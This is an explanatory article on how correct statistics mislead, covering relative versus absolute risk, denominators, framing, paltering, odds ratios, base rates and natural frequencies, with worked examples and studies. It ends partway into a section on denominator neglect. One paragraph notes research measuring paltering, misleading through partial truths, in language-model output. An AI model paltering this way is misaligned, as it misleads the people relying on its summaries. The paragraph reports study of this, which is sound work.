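# Misleading with accurate statistics: relative risk, denominators and chart design

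## How a correct number can leave a false impression

Correct statistics can mislead because whoever reports them chooses which outcome to count, what to compare it with, what to divide it by and how to word or draw the result. Each choice can shift a reader's judgment. The presenter who makes these choices may be a scientist, a company, a minister or an AI system that summarises data. Some readers are decision-makers who must act on the figures.

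In an invented example, an inspection programme is meant to prevent serious failures at industrial sites, but inspectors sometimes shut down a site when nothing is wrong. The table shows the results per 10,000 site-years, where a site-year is one site running for one year.

| Outcome, per 10,000 site-years | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 4 | 2 |
| Needless shutdowns | 30 | 34 |

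One presenter reports that the programme halves serious failures and raises needless shutdowns by 13%. Another reports, also correctly, that it prevents 2 serious failures and causes 4 needless shutdowns per 10,000 site-years. A site owner who hears only the first version will probably sign up, because the benefit looks much larger than the harm. One who hears only the second will probably decline, because the programme causes two unwanted events for each one it prevents.

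Leaving aside inspection costs, the programme is worth having if one serious failure does more damage than two needless shutdowns. Readers can't work out that threshold from the first version, because 50% and 13% are shares of different starting numbers. They can work it out from the second, but that version may also lead them to treat a failure and a shutdown as equally serious.

### Risks, rates and denominators

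Figures like these are fractions. The numerator is the count of events, and the denominator is the group or quantity that count is divided by. A risk is the share of an initially unaffected group that has the event within a stated period. A rate is how often the event happens in a defined population over a period of time. Strict users of the word "rate" reserve it for figures with time in the denominator, but many epidemiologists use it more loosely. These definitions follow *Measures of Risk*, a lesson in *Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice*, a self-study course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

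Strictly speaking, the table shows rates rather than risks. The distinction hardly matters for events this uncommon, so 4 failures per 10,000 site-years means that a site has about a 0.04% risk of failing in any one year. The baseline risk is how often the outcome occurs without the programme, which is 4 per 10,000 for failures and 30 per 10,000 for shutdowns.

The choice of denominator can greatly change how large a figure appears. In the United States in 2003, according to *Measures of Risk*, HIV disease accounted for 0.5% of all deaths and 5.3% of deaths among people aged 25 to 44. Both percentages are shares of deaths, not of people alive, so neither measures a person's risk of dying of HIV. A reader who took 5.3% for a young adult's chance of dying of the disease would be badly wrong, even though the published number is correct.

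Scale similarly affects how people judge a rate. For a company with 100 sites, the inspection programme prevents one serious failure every 50 years and adds one needless shutdown every 25. For a regulator responsible for 50,000 sites, it prevents 10 failures and adds 20 shutdowns every year. The rates are identical, but the company might reasonably doubt that the programme is worthwhile even if the regulator does not.

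### What readers add to the figure

The claim that a programme "halves serious failures" literally means only that the failure rate with the programme is half the rate without it. Most readers will infer more, and may suppose that failures were common enough to be worth halving, or that a presenter who leads with this number thinks well of the programme.

Listeners can reasonably draw inferences from how a speaker words a fact. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that a speaker who could call a cup a quarter full or three-quarters empty does not choose between the two at random. The choice depends partly on what the speaker knows and thinks. They argue from elementary probability that if speakers are more likely to use wording A when some condition holds than when it doesn't, hearing A should make a listener more confident of that condition than hearing wording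 B would.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all presenters believe in the programmes they describe, and that 80% of believers use relative figures ("halves"), compared with 40% of doubters. A reader who sees a relative figure should then estimate a two in three chance that the presenter is a believer. If the figure is absolute ("2 fewer per 10,000"), the estimate should be one in four. This inference is sensible when listening to an honest colleague, but a presenter who knows that people make it can exploit it by choosing the wording for its effect.

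### When a true summary misleads

A presentation is misleading if a fair summary would have left a typical reader closer to the conclusion they would draw from the full data. This standard applies regardless of which conclusion the presenter thinks is right.

Humpherson (2020), in *Misleadingness*, applies a two-part test to an imaginary example for the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees official statistics in the UK. A justice minister complains that courts took 3 weeks over a case in 2010 and 10 weeks in 2019. Both figures match the published statistics, but in 2017 the statisticians switched from counting only time in court to counting all the time that passed. Measured the same way in both years, the time rose from 9 weeks to 10. Humpherson first asks whether the statement fairly reflects the statistics, which it does not. He then asks whether a reasonable hearer who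 learned the rest would form a different view, which they probably would.

A claim can mislead without being false. In an example from OSR's *A new definition*, interest rates fall from March to April but remain higher than at the start of the year. Reporting that rates fell between March and April is correct. Saying "interest rates are falling" could mislead, and saying "interest rates are at an all-time low" is false.

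For the inspection programme, the result of the test depends on the owner. If an owner signs up after reading that failures halve, but would have refused after seeing all four numbers, the summary misled that owner into signing up. An owner who would have signed up either way may still have got an inflated idea of the benefit from the summary.

The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. An analyst may report relative figures out of habit, or because the last person to fill in the form did, and readers are misled just as they would be if a lobbyist had planned it. Intent is also hard to establish from outside. Humpherson notes that the UK's Advertising Standards Authority judges an advertisement by its likely effect on consumers and explicitly disregards the marketer's intentions. OSR considered using intent in its own casework but decided against it because it was difficult, subjective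 and likely to cause needless controversy.

The test is hard to apply, partly because readers differ in what they know. In late 2023 the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, claimed that "debt is falling". There was some support for this, since an upward revision to GDP had lowered the debt ratio in the most recent months, and official forecasts had debt falling as a share of GDP later in the decade. Debt nonetheless stood at 97.8% of GDP in October. A specialist might have guessed which measure and period Sunak had in mind. OSR judged that the average person would have taken him to mean that debt was already falling or that government decisions had lowered it, and that neither was true. Humpherson concedes that a regulator can only estimate what people understood unless it surveys them before and after they learn the full facts. Researchers can get better evidence by giving one group the summary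 and another the full data, then comparing their answers.

Differences in values cause more trouble. Two owners can fully understand the whole inspection table and still disagree, because one thinks a serious failure is as bad as a hundred needless shutdowns and the other thinks it is about as bad as one. The full data therefore support no single decision that a summary could lead them both away from. OSR has responded by limiting its definition to descriptive statements, those about how things are, and asking whether the wider evidence supports them. That suits a regulator that has to stay neutral on policy, but it can let misleading statements through. "Halves serious failures and raises shutdowns by 13%" is a descriptive statement that the evidence fully supports, so on a strict reading it would pass. Only a test of how a statement affects readers can catch it. OSR does still refer to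 a "reasonable person" when it judges cases.

### Framing and paltering

Psychologists call the effect of wording on choice *framing*. In the standard demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the certain result was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose that programme. When the same result was described to a second group as "400 people will die", 22% chose it.

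The result has mostly held up, though the effect is smaller. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) reports that a replication by 36 teams found an effect between 53% and 67% as large as the original. In autumn 2020, he gave 1,000 Americans a version rewritten around Covid-19 and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from that year found an effect at least as large as the 36 teams had. Wording clearly can change people's choices between identical options, but nobody has established when it will.

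The two inspection summaries leave out facts, which gives a presenter more room to shape the reader's impression than Tversky and Kahneman's experiment allowed. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) separates frames that describe the same facts in different words from frames that emphasise different facts. "200 saved" and "400 die" are the first kind once the reader knows the total is 600. The inspection summaries are the second kind, since each omits the baseline risk and neither can be worked out from the other. A reader who has both can work out the baseline, because if 2 fewer failures amount to a halving, there must have been 4.

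Deliberately misleading someone with a correct number is a form of *paltering*, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. It differs from lying, which requires a false statement, and from omission, which requires only silence. In one of the paper's examples, a seller's sales have grown for ten years, but the seller expects no growth next year. When a buyer asks about next year, the seller replies that sales have grown consistently for a decade.

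People seem to find it easier to palter, or mislead with a true statement, than to lie. In one experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 550 online participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Some could either admit the fault or answer, truthfully, that the car had started without trouble in severe cold the week before; 71% gave the evasive answer. Others could either admit the fault or deny it, and 55% lied, even though the lie carried better odds of a sale. Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, 52% of whom said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations. The survey deserves more caution than the experiments. It relies on self-report, and there are questions about who collected its data. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, part of an effort to trace the data behind papers co-written by Francesca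 Gino, three of her four co-authors state that she helped collect the data for the survey but not for the experiments. Only one of them still holds the raw survey data.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) includes paltering among the behaviours to measure in the output of language models, and defines it as text that "strategically uses partial truths" to mislead or obscure essential truths. Whether a language model acts strategically is a hard question, but researchers can measure what its readers come to believe without answering it.

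### Which selections distort

Presenters can't include every fact, so a useful test of an omission is whether including the missing fact would change the typical reader's conclusion. Even the four-number table leaves out what the inspections cost, how bad the failures were and how many site-years the figures are based on. The number of site-years could matter a lot. If the evidence came from just 10,000 site-years with the programme and 10,000 without, it would include only six failures, and chance alone could easily split them four to two. Leaving out the names of the sites would probably change nobody's mind.

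A presenter chooses which outcome to count, whether to mention side effects, which groups to compare, the first and last dates, and the denominator. The presenter also decides whether to give a change as a share of the baseline or as a number of cases, whether to break the total down by subgroup, which records to exclude, which statistical model to run and, after running several, which result to publish. Other choices include a chart's scale, the wording, particularly any verb that implies a cause, and whether to keep a warning that came with the data. OSR's *2025/26 casework themes* describes a Conservative Party graphic of new homes whose vertical axis did not start at zero, which made 221,409 look about twice as large as 208,600 when it was around 6% larger. Humpherson's *Whose line is it anyway?* recounts how a show on the television channel GB News made a simple comparison of groups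 from official Covid-19 vaccine statistics. The agency that published them had warned that vaccinated and unvaccinated people differed in risk, behaviour and testing, and that no one should use the raw data to estimate how well the vaccines worked.

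## Relative risk and absolute risk

The inspection programme reduces serious failures from 4 to 2 per 10,000 site-years. Researchers have several standard ways of summarising such a change in a single figure. In the table, p₀ is the baseline risk, without the programme, and p₁ is the risk with it.

| Measure | Formula | Serious failures | Needless shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk, or risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 0.50 | 1.13 |
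| Relative risk reduction | (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ | 50% | −13% (a rise) |
| Absolute risk reduction | p₀ − p₁ | 2 per 10,000 | −4 per 10,000 (a rise) |
| Number needed to treat | 1 / (p₀ − p₁) | 5,000 site-years | 2,500 site-years per added shutdown |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 0.50 | 1.13 |

The term "number needed to treat" comes from medicine. Here it means that, on average, 5,000 sites must run the programme for a year to prevent one serious failure. When the programme makes an outcome more common, as it does with shutdowns, researchers drop the minus sign and call the figure the number needed to harm. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

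Anyone who knows p₀ and p₁ can calculate all five measures, but nobody can recover the pair from just one of them.

### The same 50% at different baselines

Suppose the programme halves serious failures at three kinds of site, and adds 4 needless shutdowns per 10,000 site-years at each.

| Type of site | Failures per 10,000 site-years, without and with | Failures prevented | Number needed to treat | Shutdowns added per failure prevented |
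|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very safe | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 50,000 | 20 |
| Original example | 4 and 2 | 2 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Hazardous | 400 and 200 | 200 | 50 | 0.02 |

"Halves serious failures" is true at all three kinds of site, but an owner who thinks one failure is as bad as ten needless shutdowns should want the programme only at the second and third.

Reviews in 1996 and 2002 reported that breast-cancer screening cut deaths from the disease by 24% and 21%, and health leaflets and websites then advertised a benefit of 20% or 25%. In absolute terms, deaths fell from about five to four in every 1,000 women (Gigerenzer, Wegwarth and Feufel, 2010, *Misleading communication of risk*). In a survey of about 5,000 women in nine European countries, 92% either overestimated the benefit at least tenfold or did not know it. In the UK, 27% believed that screening 1,000 women would prevent 200 deaths.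 A woman would get that answer by taking 20% of everyone screened instead of 20% of those who would otherwise have died.

Some specialists made the same mistake. Of 150 gynaecologists asked what a 25% reduction in mortality meant, 31% answered that 25 or 250 fewer women would die for every 1,000 screened. They were interpreting the figure itself, whereas the survey of women can't show that leaflets caused the women's overestimates, since many people might guess too high without having read anything.

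### Odds ratios

For rare outcomes, the odds ratio and the relative risk are almost identical, as they are for the inspection programme. They diverge once the outcome affects more than about 10% of people. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, a paper on clinical trials, gives an example in which 85% of patients on a drug survive for 30 days, compared with 70% on a placebo. The odds of survival are 85/15, or 5.7, with the drug and 70/30, or 2.3, without it. The odds ratio is therefore 2.4, while the relative risk (here a relative chance of surviving) is only 1.2. Misreading 2.4 as "2.4 times as likely to survive" would imply an impossible survival rate of 168% (2.4 × 70%) for treated patients.

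The choice of outcome also matters. The drug cuts deaths from 30% to 15%, so a presenter could correctly report that it halves deaths, raises survival by about a fifth, multiplies the odds of survival by 2.4, or saves 15 patients in every 100.

Researchers often have good reasons to use odds ratios. Logistic regression, a common statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them directly. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that investigators in a case-control study usually can't calculate a relative risk, because they decide how many people with the disease to include. But people retelling a result in ordinary language can easily mistake an odds ratio for a relative risk. In a trial of subsidised malaria tests described in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, the odds ratio was 2.7, but people who got the subsidy were only 1.45 times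 as likely to take a test.

### Mismatched framing

A presenter can also switch from relative to absolute risk halfway through a sentence. "The programme halves serious failures and adds only 4 needless shutdowns per 10,000 site-years" is correct, but it makes the programme sound better than a summary using one measure would. An opponent could reply, also correctly, that the programme prevents only 2 failures per 10,000 site-years and raises needless shutdowns by 13%. Neither version lets a site owner weigh the benefit against the harm.

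*Mismatched framing* means giving benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms. *Mismatched Framing*, an article by the British campaign for the honest use of statistics Straight Statistics, cites a study of papers published in the *BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA* between 2004 and 2006. About a third of the papers that gave both benefits and harms expressed them in different terms.

Wegwarth (2014), in *Transparent Risk Communication in Cancer Screening*, describes presenting benefits as relative risks and harms as absolute risks as using "2 different currencies" to make a treatment or screening test look more compelling to patients, doctors and policy makers. Her example is a European trial in which screening reduced prostate-cancer deaths by 20%. For every 1,000 men screened, doctors also diagnosed and treated 36 for cancers that would never have troubled them. A leaflet that set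 "20%" beside "3.6%" would make the benefit look much larger than the harm, but the 20% is a share of prostate-cancer deaths, while the 3.6% is a share of all the men screened.

Harms also seem to make a stronger impression when stated in relative terms, though most experiments on risk formats concern benefits. In *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004) asked 952 adults in Michigan whether they would recommend a drug against bone disease to a female friend. At first about 67% said yes. Fewer said yes after hearing that the drug raised the risk of breast cancer, and the drop was significantly larger when the added risk was given in relative terms. A presenter can avoid some of that drop by stating the harms in absolute terms.

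### The 1995 pill warning

In October 1995 the UK's Committee on the Safety of Medicines warned doctors and pharmacists that "third-generation" contraceptive pills doubled the risk of venous thromboembolism compared with the older second-generation pills. In this condition, blood clots form in deep veins, and a clot can kill if it moves to the lungs. The committee was responding to three research projects, according to the BBC.

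The risk of a clot was small before it doubled. The review *Ischemic Stroke in Women* puts it at 2 to 3 per 10,000 pill users a year. Even if that were the risk on the older pills, doubling it would add no more than 3 clots per 10,000 women a year. NZ Skeptics' *A Bitter Pill?* (2000) assumes that one clot in 50 is fatal, and on the worst estimate puts the risk of death at about 1 in 250,000 per year of pill use.

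Many thousands of women changed pills or stopped taking them. The BBC reported that abortions rose by 8% the following year, an increase of about 13,000. The Independent's *Health* reported almost 30,000 unintended pregnancies, leading to 14,000 extra abortions and 12,500 extra births. These figures compare one period with another, so they may include changes unrelated to the warning.

They also don't fit well with prescription records. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found that the share of pill users who had no prescription for any pill six months later was the same as a year earlier. Women mainly switched from third-generation to second-generation pills. The paper recommends warning women in any future scare that a pill can fail if they switch incorrectly. Some of the pregnancies may therefore have followed badly managed switches or short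 gaps in use, rather than decisions to give up the pill for good.

The committee had reason for concern. Researchers have since argued about how real the difference was, but a later meta-analysis described in *Ischemic Stroke in Women* put the risk on third-generation pills at 1.7 times that on second-generation ones. A regulator also has to consider risks small enough for an individual to ignore. *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism* reports that more than 150 million women worldwide were taking the pill in 2019. One extra clot per 10,000 of them each year would mean more than 15,000 extra clots a year.

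Any estimate of how many pregnancies the word "doubled" caused is a guess, because nobody can know what would have happened if the 1995 warning had included the absolute risks. But a woman who heard only that word could not tell whether her risk had gone from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 or from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. Official advice later changed to describe the risks as "very small" and to leave the choice of pill to each woman and her doctor.

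### What experiments find

In a typical experiment, researchers describe the same treatment to different groups in different terms. In one from 1993, 57% of patients chose a hypothetical medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms, and 15% chose it when they read the benefit in absolute terms. The wording also affected doctors in a 2011 trial, where 94% agreed that a new drug was effective when its effect on mortality was expressed in relative terms, and 68% agreed when it was expressed in absolute terms. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) recount both results in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*.

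The best-known review of such experiments is by Akl and colleagues (2011), for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research. It covers 35 studies and 83 comparisons. According to Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, people perceived a reduction in risk as larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, and found it more persuasive, by 0.66, when it was given as a relative figure rather than an absolute one. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means that the average reader of the relative figure was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those who read the absolute one. The result for perceived size is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.79. Health professionals and consumers did not differ overall.

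Akl and colleagues found almost no difference in how well people understood the two formats, but Understanding Uncertainty's *"Official": it does matter how risk statistics are presented* points out that this result rests on only three studies. None of the comparisons in the review measured what people actually did, and none of the studies involved policy makers.

An earlier meta-analysis of 31 experiments also found that people judged treatments more favourably when they were described in relative terms, but the size of the effect varied widely. Differences in how the studies worded their relative and absolute figures explained much of this variation. The effect at first looked smaller among doctors, but other differences in study design largely explained that.

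Newer reviews strengthen the finding on persuasion. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), written for the Making Numbers Meaningful project, reviews research on how lay readers respond to differences between health risks. In 14 of 17 findings, people were more inclined to act when shown a relative reduction than when shown two absolute risks or the difference between them. The studies mostly measured intentions, not behaviour.

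Evidence on comprehension is much thinner. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, by the same team, rated most of it weak or insufficient. One good study found that people were better at picking the most effective of several treatments when they were given relative reductions. Two others found that people calculated a difference in risk more accurately from a pair of percentages. If two treatments start from the same baseline, the one with the larger relative reduction is better, so people can compare them without further arithmetic. But the relative figure alone doesn't show whether either treatment is worth taking.

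A relative figure can persuade more patients without misleading them. Perhaps 57% was the right share of patients to choose that medicine, and the absolute figure put too many of them off. Akl and colleagues were unsure which format best helps people decide in line with their own values.

### The BBC experiment

Farmer and colleagues used a real news story to compare what readers believed with the true risks. For just over a day in March 2019, the BBC News website carried two versions of a report that people who ate more mushrooms were less likely to have mild cognitive impairment. One version gave the risks as roughly 9 in 100 for people who ate more than two portions a week and 19 in 100 for those who ate fewer than one. The other reported only that eating more than two portions lowered the chances by 50%. A link at the end of the story led to a survey, and the researchers analysed responses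 from 1,093 readers.

Of those who had read the relative version, 189 had to guess the absolute risks. Their median guesses were 17 and 9 in 100, close to the true 19 and 9, but about 97% of them were individually wrong. The median error was 11 percentage points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower. Thirty gave answers in which mushrooms raised the risk. Readers of the absolute version who had to recall the two numbers had a median error of zero.

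The gap in accuracy shows how much information the shorter wording leaves out, though it is unsurprising, since remembering a number is easier than guessing it. Including the absolute risks seems to have had no drawback for the BBC, since readers rated the two versions as equally interesting and, unless they had just been asked to guess the absolute risks, equally easy to understand.

In this experiment, the guesses scattered widely on both sides of the truth and the errors largely cancelled out, which complicates the older view that relative figures lead nearly everyone to overestimate an effect. Someone making a decision from their own guess alone could still be far off. The older studies could also still be right about persuasion, because a reader might guess 17 and 9 correctly and yet find "50%" more impressive. Farmer and colleagues did not ask whether participants planned to eat more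 mushrooms.

The cancelling probably also depends on the risk being fairly common. Farmer and colleagues doubt that it would happen with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, or where a misconception about the danger is widespread. Breast-cancer screening, where the baseline is about 5 in 1,000, supports that doubt, since so many of the women surveyed erred in the same direction. The BBC sample was also self-selected. Its average age was 52, and about 80% had a degree.

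### Officials

Akl and colleagues found no studies of policy makers, but there is some evidence on people who allocate public money. Fahey and colleagues (*BMJ*, 1995) sent a questionnaire to members of 13 health authorities in the Anglia and Oxford region of England, and 182 took part. The members rated their willingness to fund a mammography programme and a cardiac rehabilitation programme. They saw the same research results in four forms: relative risk reduction, absolute risk reduction, the share of patients who stayed free of the event, and number needed to treat.

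Both programmes scored significantly higher when the results were presented as relative reductions. The gap was wider for mammography, as one would expect, because its target outcome is rarer and the same relative reduction therefore means a smaller absolute one. However, the members were only rating proposals on paper, and a real funding decision would involve costs, colleagues and time to ask questions.

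More recent work suggests that officials have trouble judging the size of an effect even when the measure stays the same. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government policymakers to value hypothetical programmes that differed in how many people they reached, what kind of outcome they affected and how long the effects lasted. The elasticity of value to impact was 0.33, so doubling a programme's impact raised the value they gave it by only about 26%. Showing programmes side by side, or converting their features into one overall measure of impact, raised the elasticity by 0.20, so doubling the impact then raised the value by about 44%. Members of the public were less sensitive to impact than the policymakers.

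### Problems with the number needed to treat

The number needed to treat expresses an absolute effect as a count of people. In the experiments in the Cochrane review, people understood it less well than either the relative or the absolute reduction, and thought the same effect was smaller when they saw it in this form. One reason may be that a larger number means a weaker treatment.

The number needed to treat also means little without a time period. In Cochrane's example, an osteoporosis drug cuts the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%, so 20 people must take it to prevent one fracture. Understanding Uncertainty gives the example of statins that cut the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from 10% to 8%, for a number needed to treat of 50. That is two and a half times the osteoporosis figure, but it covers ten years of treatment rather than three. Preventing one fracture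 takes 60 person-years of treatment, while preventing one heart attack or stroke takes 500, more than eight times as many.

The number needed to treat is also hard to interpret when the evidence is uncertain. It is one divided by the absolute risk reduction, so it has no value if that reduction is zero. When a study can't rule out that a treatment does nothing, the plausible results include numbers needed to treat with no upper limit, as well as numbers needed to harm.

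### The case for relative figures

One good reason to use relative measures is that they tend to carry over better from one population to another. Suppose a trial finds that a drug cuts the risk of death from 2% to 1%, preventing one death per 100 patients. If the drug works by halving the risk, it would prevent five deaths per 100 among patients who face a 10% risk. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk Reduction* cites evidence that relative effects are, on average, more consistent than absolute ones. Relative measures also help researchers judge whether a link is causal, and the statistician Jerome Cornfield favoured them for that purpose in his work on smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s, as *Statins in the Cause and Prevention of Cancer* recounts.

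However, relative risk is consistent across baselines only on average. BMJ's *Additional reason to require reporting of underlying rates* (2011), a reader's letter, objects that relative risk tends to shift with the baseline. As an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between groups in their rates of suffering it tends to grow, while the relative difference in their rates of avoiding it tends to shrink. The trial with 70% and 85% survival shows why both ratios cannot stay constant. If the drug always multiplied survival by 1.21, 109% of patients would survive in a hospital where 90% survive without it. If it always halved deaths, 95% would survive. Both ratios come from the same trial, but at most one can hold at a different baseline.

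*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) argues that the absolute difference may often be the easier measure to transfer to another population. Statisticians then need to adjust only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect, such as age if a drug helps older people more. For other measures, they generally also have to adjust for characteristics that merely make the outcome more likely.

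Absolute figures are not always clearer. Farmer and colleagues note that "unemployment rises by 18,000" can sound more sensational than the proportional change. They also suggest that a relative figure may suit a rare but severe danger that people can easily avoid, for example by wearing a seat belt.

The usual remedy is to report both relative and absolute risk. Reporting standards for trials already advise this, but publications still mostly give relative risks. Giving both helps less if readers have to calculate the absolute benefit themselves. In the 1993 experiment, only 28% of people could identify it from a baseline risk and a relative reduction. Adding absolute figures also does not remove the influence of the relative figure, which Benda and colleagues found strengthened intentions even alongside other statistics. Giving the risk with and without the treatment, over the same period,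 means readers don't have to do the arithmetic. The relative reduction is then most useful to readers whose baseline risk differs from the one given.

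## Base rates and frequencies: who is counted in the denominator

An accuracy figure, like a relative risk, can mislead if the presenter leaves out the *base rate*, which is how common a condition is before anyone tests for it. Suppose 1 machine in 1,000 has a dangerous fault, and an alarm goes off for 99% of faulty machines (its *sensitivity*) and 1% of sound ones (its *false positive rate*). The table shows the results for 100,000 machines.

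| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm goes off | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%. The manufacturer can still truthfully advertise the alarm as 99% accurate, because it gives the correct result for 99,000 of the 100,000 machines. A critic can just as truthfully say that 91% of its alarms are false. An engineer deciding whether to shut down a machine after an alarm needs the share of alarms that are right, and could easily mistake the advertised 99% for it.

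The critic's figure can mislead too. A machine that sets off the alarm has a 9% chance of being faulty, compared with 0.1% for machines overall, and only 1 of the 98,902 machines that pass is faulty. If a follow-up check costs little, the alarm is well worth having. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to an alarm's value, because an alarm that never went off would still be right about 99.9% of machines.

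### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the percentages. P(fault | alarm) means the probability of a fault given that the alarm has gone off:

P(fault | alarm) = P(fault) × P(alarm | fault) / [P(fault) × P(alarm | fault) + P(no fault) × P(alarm | no fault)]

= (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01)

= 0.00099 / 0.01098, or about 9%

Multiplying the top and bottom of the last fraction by 100,000 turns it back into 99 out of 1,098.

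The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on the base rate of faults. If 1 machine in 100 were faulty, half of the alarms would be right. If only 1 in 10,000 were faulty, about 1% of the alarms would be right. A manufacturer could therefore test the alarm on 1,000 machines, half of them deliberately broken, and correctly report that 99% of its alarms were right (495 out of 500). A factory where faults are rare could learn very little from that figure.

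Many doctors badly misjudge how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive test. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, recount an experiment in which physicians considered a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false positive rate. When asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, 18% gave the right answer, about 2%. Another 45% said 95%, apparently by subtracting the false positive rate from 100% and ignoring the base rate.

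### Natural frequencies

Readers do better with *natural frequencies*, which are counts within one starting group. Of 100,000 machines, for example, 100 are faulty, and the alarm goes off for 99 of them. It also goes off for 999 of the 99,900 sound machines. Readers can add 99 and 999 to get the total number of alarms, and they don't have to account for the base rate separately because the counts already reflect how few machines are faulty.

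Whole numbers alone don't achieve this. "1 in 1,000 machines is faulty, the alarm detects 99 in 100 faulty machines, and it goes off for 1 in 100 sound ones" is also a set of frequencies, but each refers to a different group, so the reader still has to combine them. Psychologists disagree about why natural frequencies work. Some think the mind evolved to handle counts, while others think counts make it easier to see which groups are part of others. According to Johnson and Tubau, both camps agree that frequencies without this nested structure are not much better than percentages.

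Giving people natural frequencies instead of probabilities can make their estimates much more accurate. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment in which physicians had to work out the chance of colon cancer after a positive screening test. The answer was about 5%. Only 1 of the 24 physicians who saw probabilities came close, compared with 16 of the 24 who saw natural frequencies.

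Hoffrage and colleagues then gave 64 advanced medical students four harder problems, involving unclear test results, a test for two diseases, and combinations of two or three tests. Each student saw two problems stated as probabilities and two stated as natural frequencies. On average they solved 7% of the probability problems and 45% of the natural frequency problems.

The typical gain is smaller. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that, in a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, an average of 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an earlier conference abstract on the analysis, covers 90 effects from 30 papers. The gain shrank when both formats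 came with visual aids, which suggests that a diagram provides some of the same benefit.

About three-quarters of people still fail when the problem is given in natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many turned the counts back into probabilities, as they had been taught to in school, and then got stuck. In Chapman and Liu (2009), *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, a study of 342 college students, natural frequencies helped mainly those who were already good with numbers. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, point out that people can learn to solve these problems in either format with training.

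A presenter can also calculate the answer for the reader and write "99 of 1,098 positive results are correct". Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013) mention this alternative in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, though they also cite the Cochrane review in favour of natural frequencies over probabilities. The calculated answer holds for only one base rate. A patient with symptoms, or one who has already tested positive once, starts from a higher risk than the average person at a screening clinic.

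### Two tests in a row

Odds make it easier to update a risk repeatedly. Before the alarm goes off, the odds of a fault are 1 to 999. The alarm is 99 times as likely to go off for a faulty machine as for a sound one (99% divided by 1%), a figure called its *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 99 to 999, the same 9% chance as before. If a second alarm of equal quality also goes off, multiplying by 99 again gives 9,801 to 999, or about 91%. This assumes that the two alarms' errors are independent. If the same harmless vibration sets off both, the second alarm gives no further evidence of a fault.

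*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared the two formats in a crossover trial with 329 medical and psychology students. Each student used both formats to work out the chance that someone was infected with a virus after one positive test, and then after two.

| Correct answers | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratios |
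|---|---|---|
| After one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| After two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

With two tests, students did better using odds than natural frequencies, but about nine in ten still got the answer wrong, and they found the odds format harder to understand. Hoffrage and colleagues' students coped fairly well with natural frequencies for two tests, but they were given the counts after both tests (76 women with cancer and 38 without). Schulz and colleagues left students to work out those counts themselves. Natural frequencies probably suit a sequence of tests only when the presenter has already calculated the counts.

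### "1 in X" and the size of the denominator

How a presenter writes a risk can change how large it seems. *Denominator neglect* means focusing on the number of events and too little on the size of the group. It can produce *ratio bias*, in which 100 in 1,000 seems like a bigger risk than 10 in 100.

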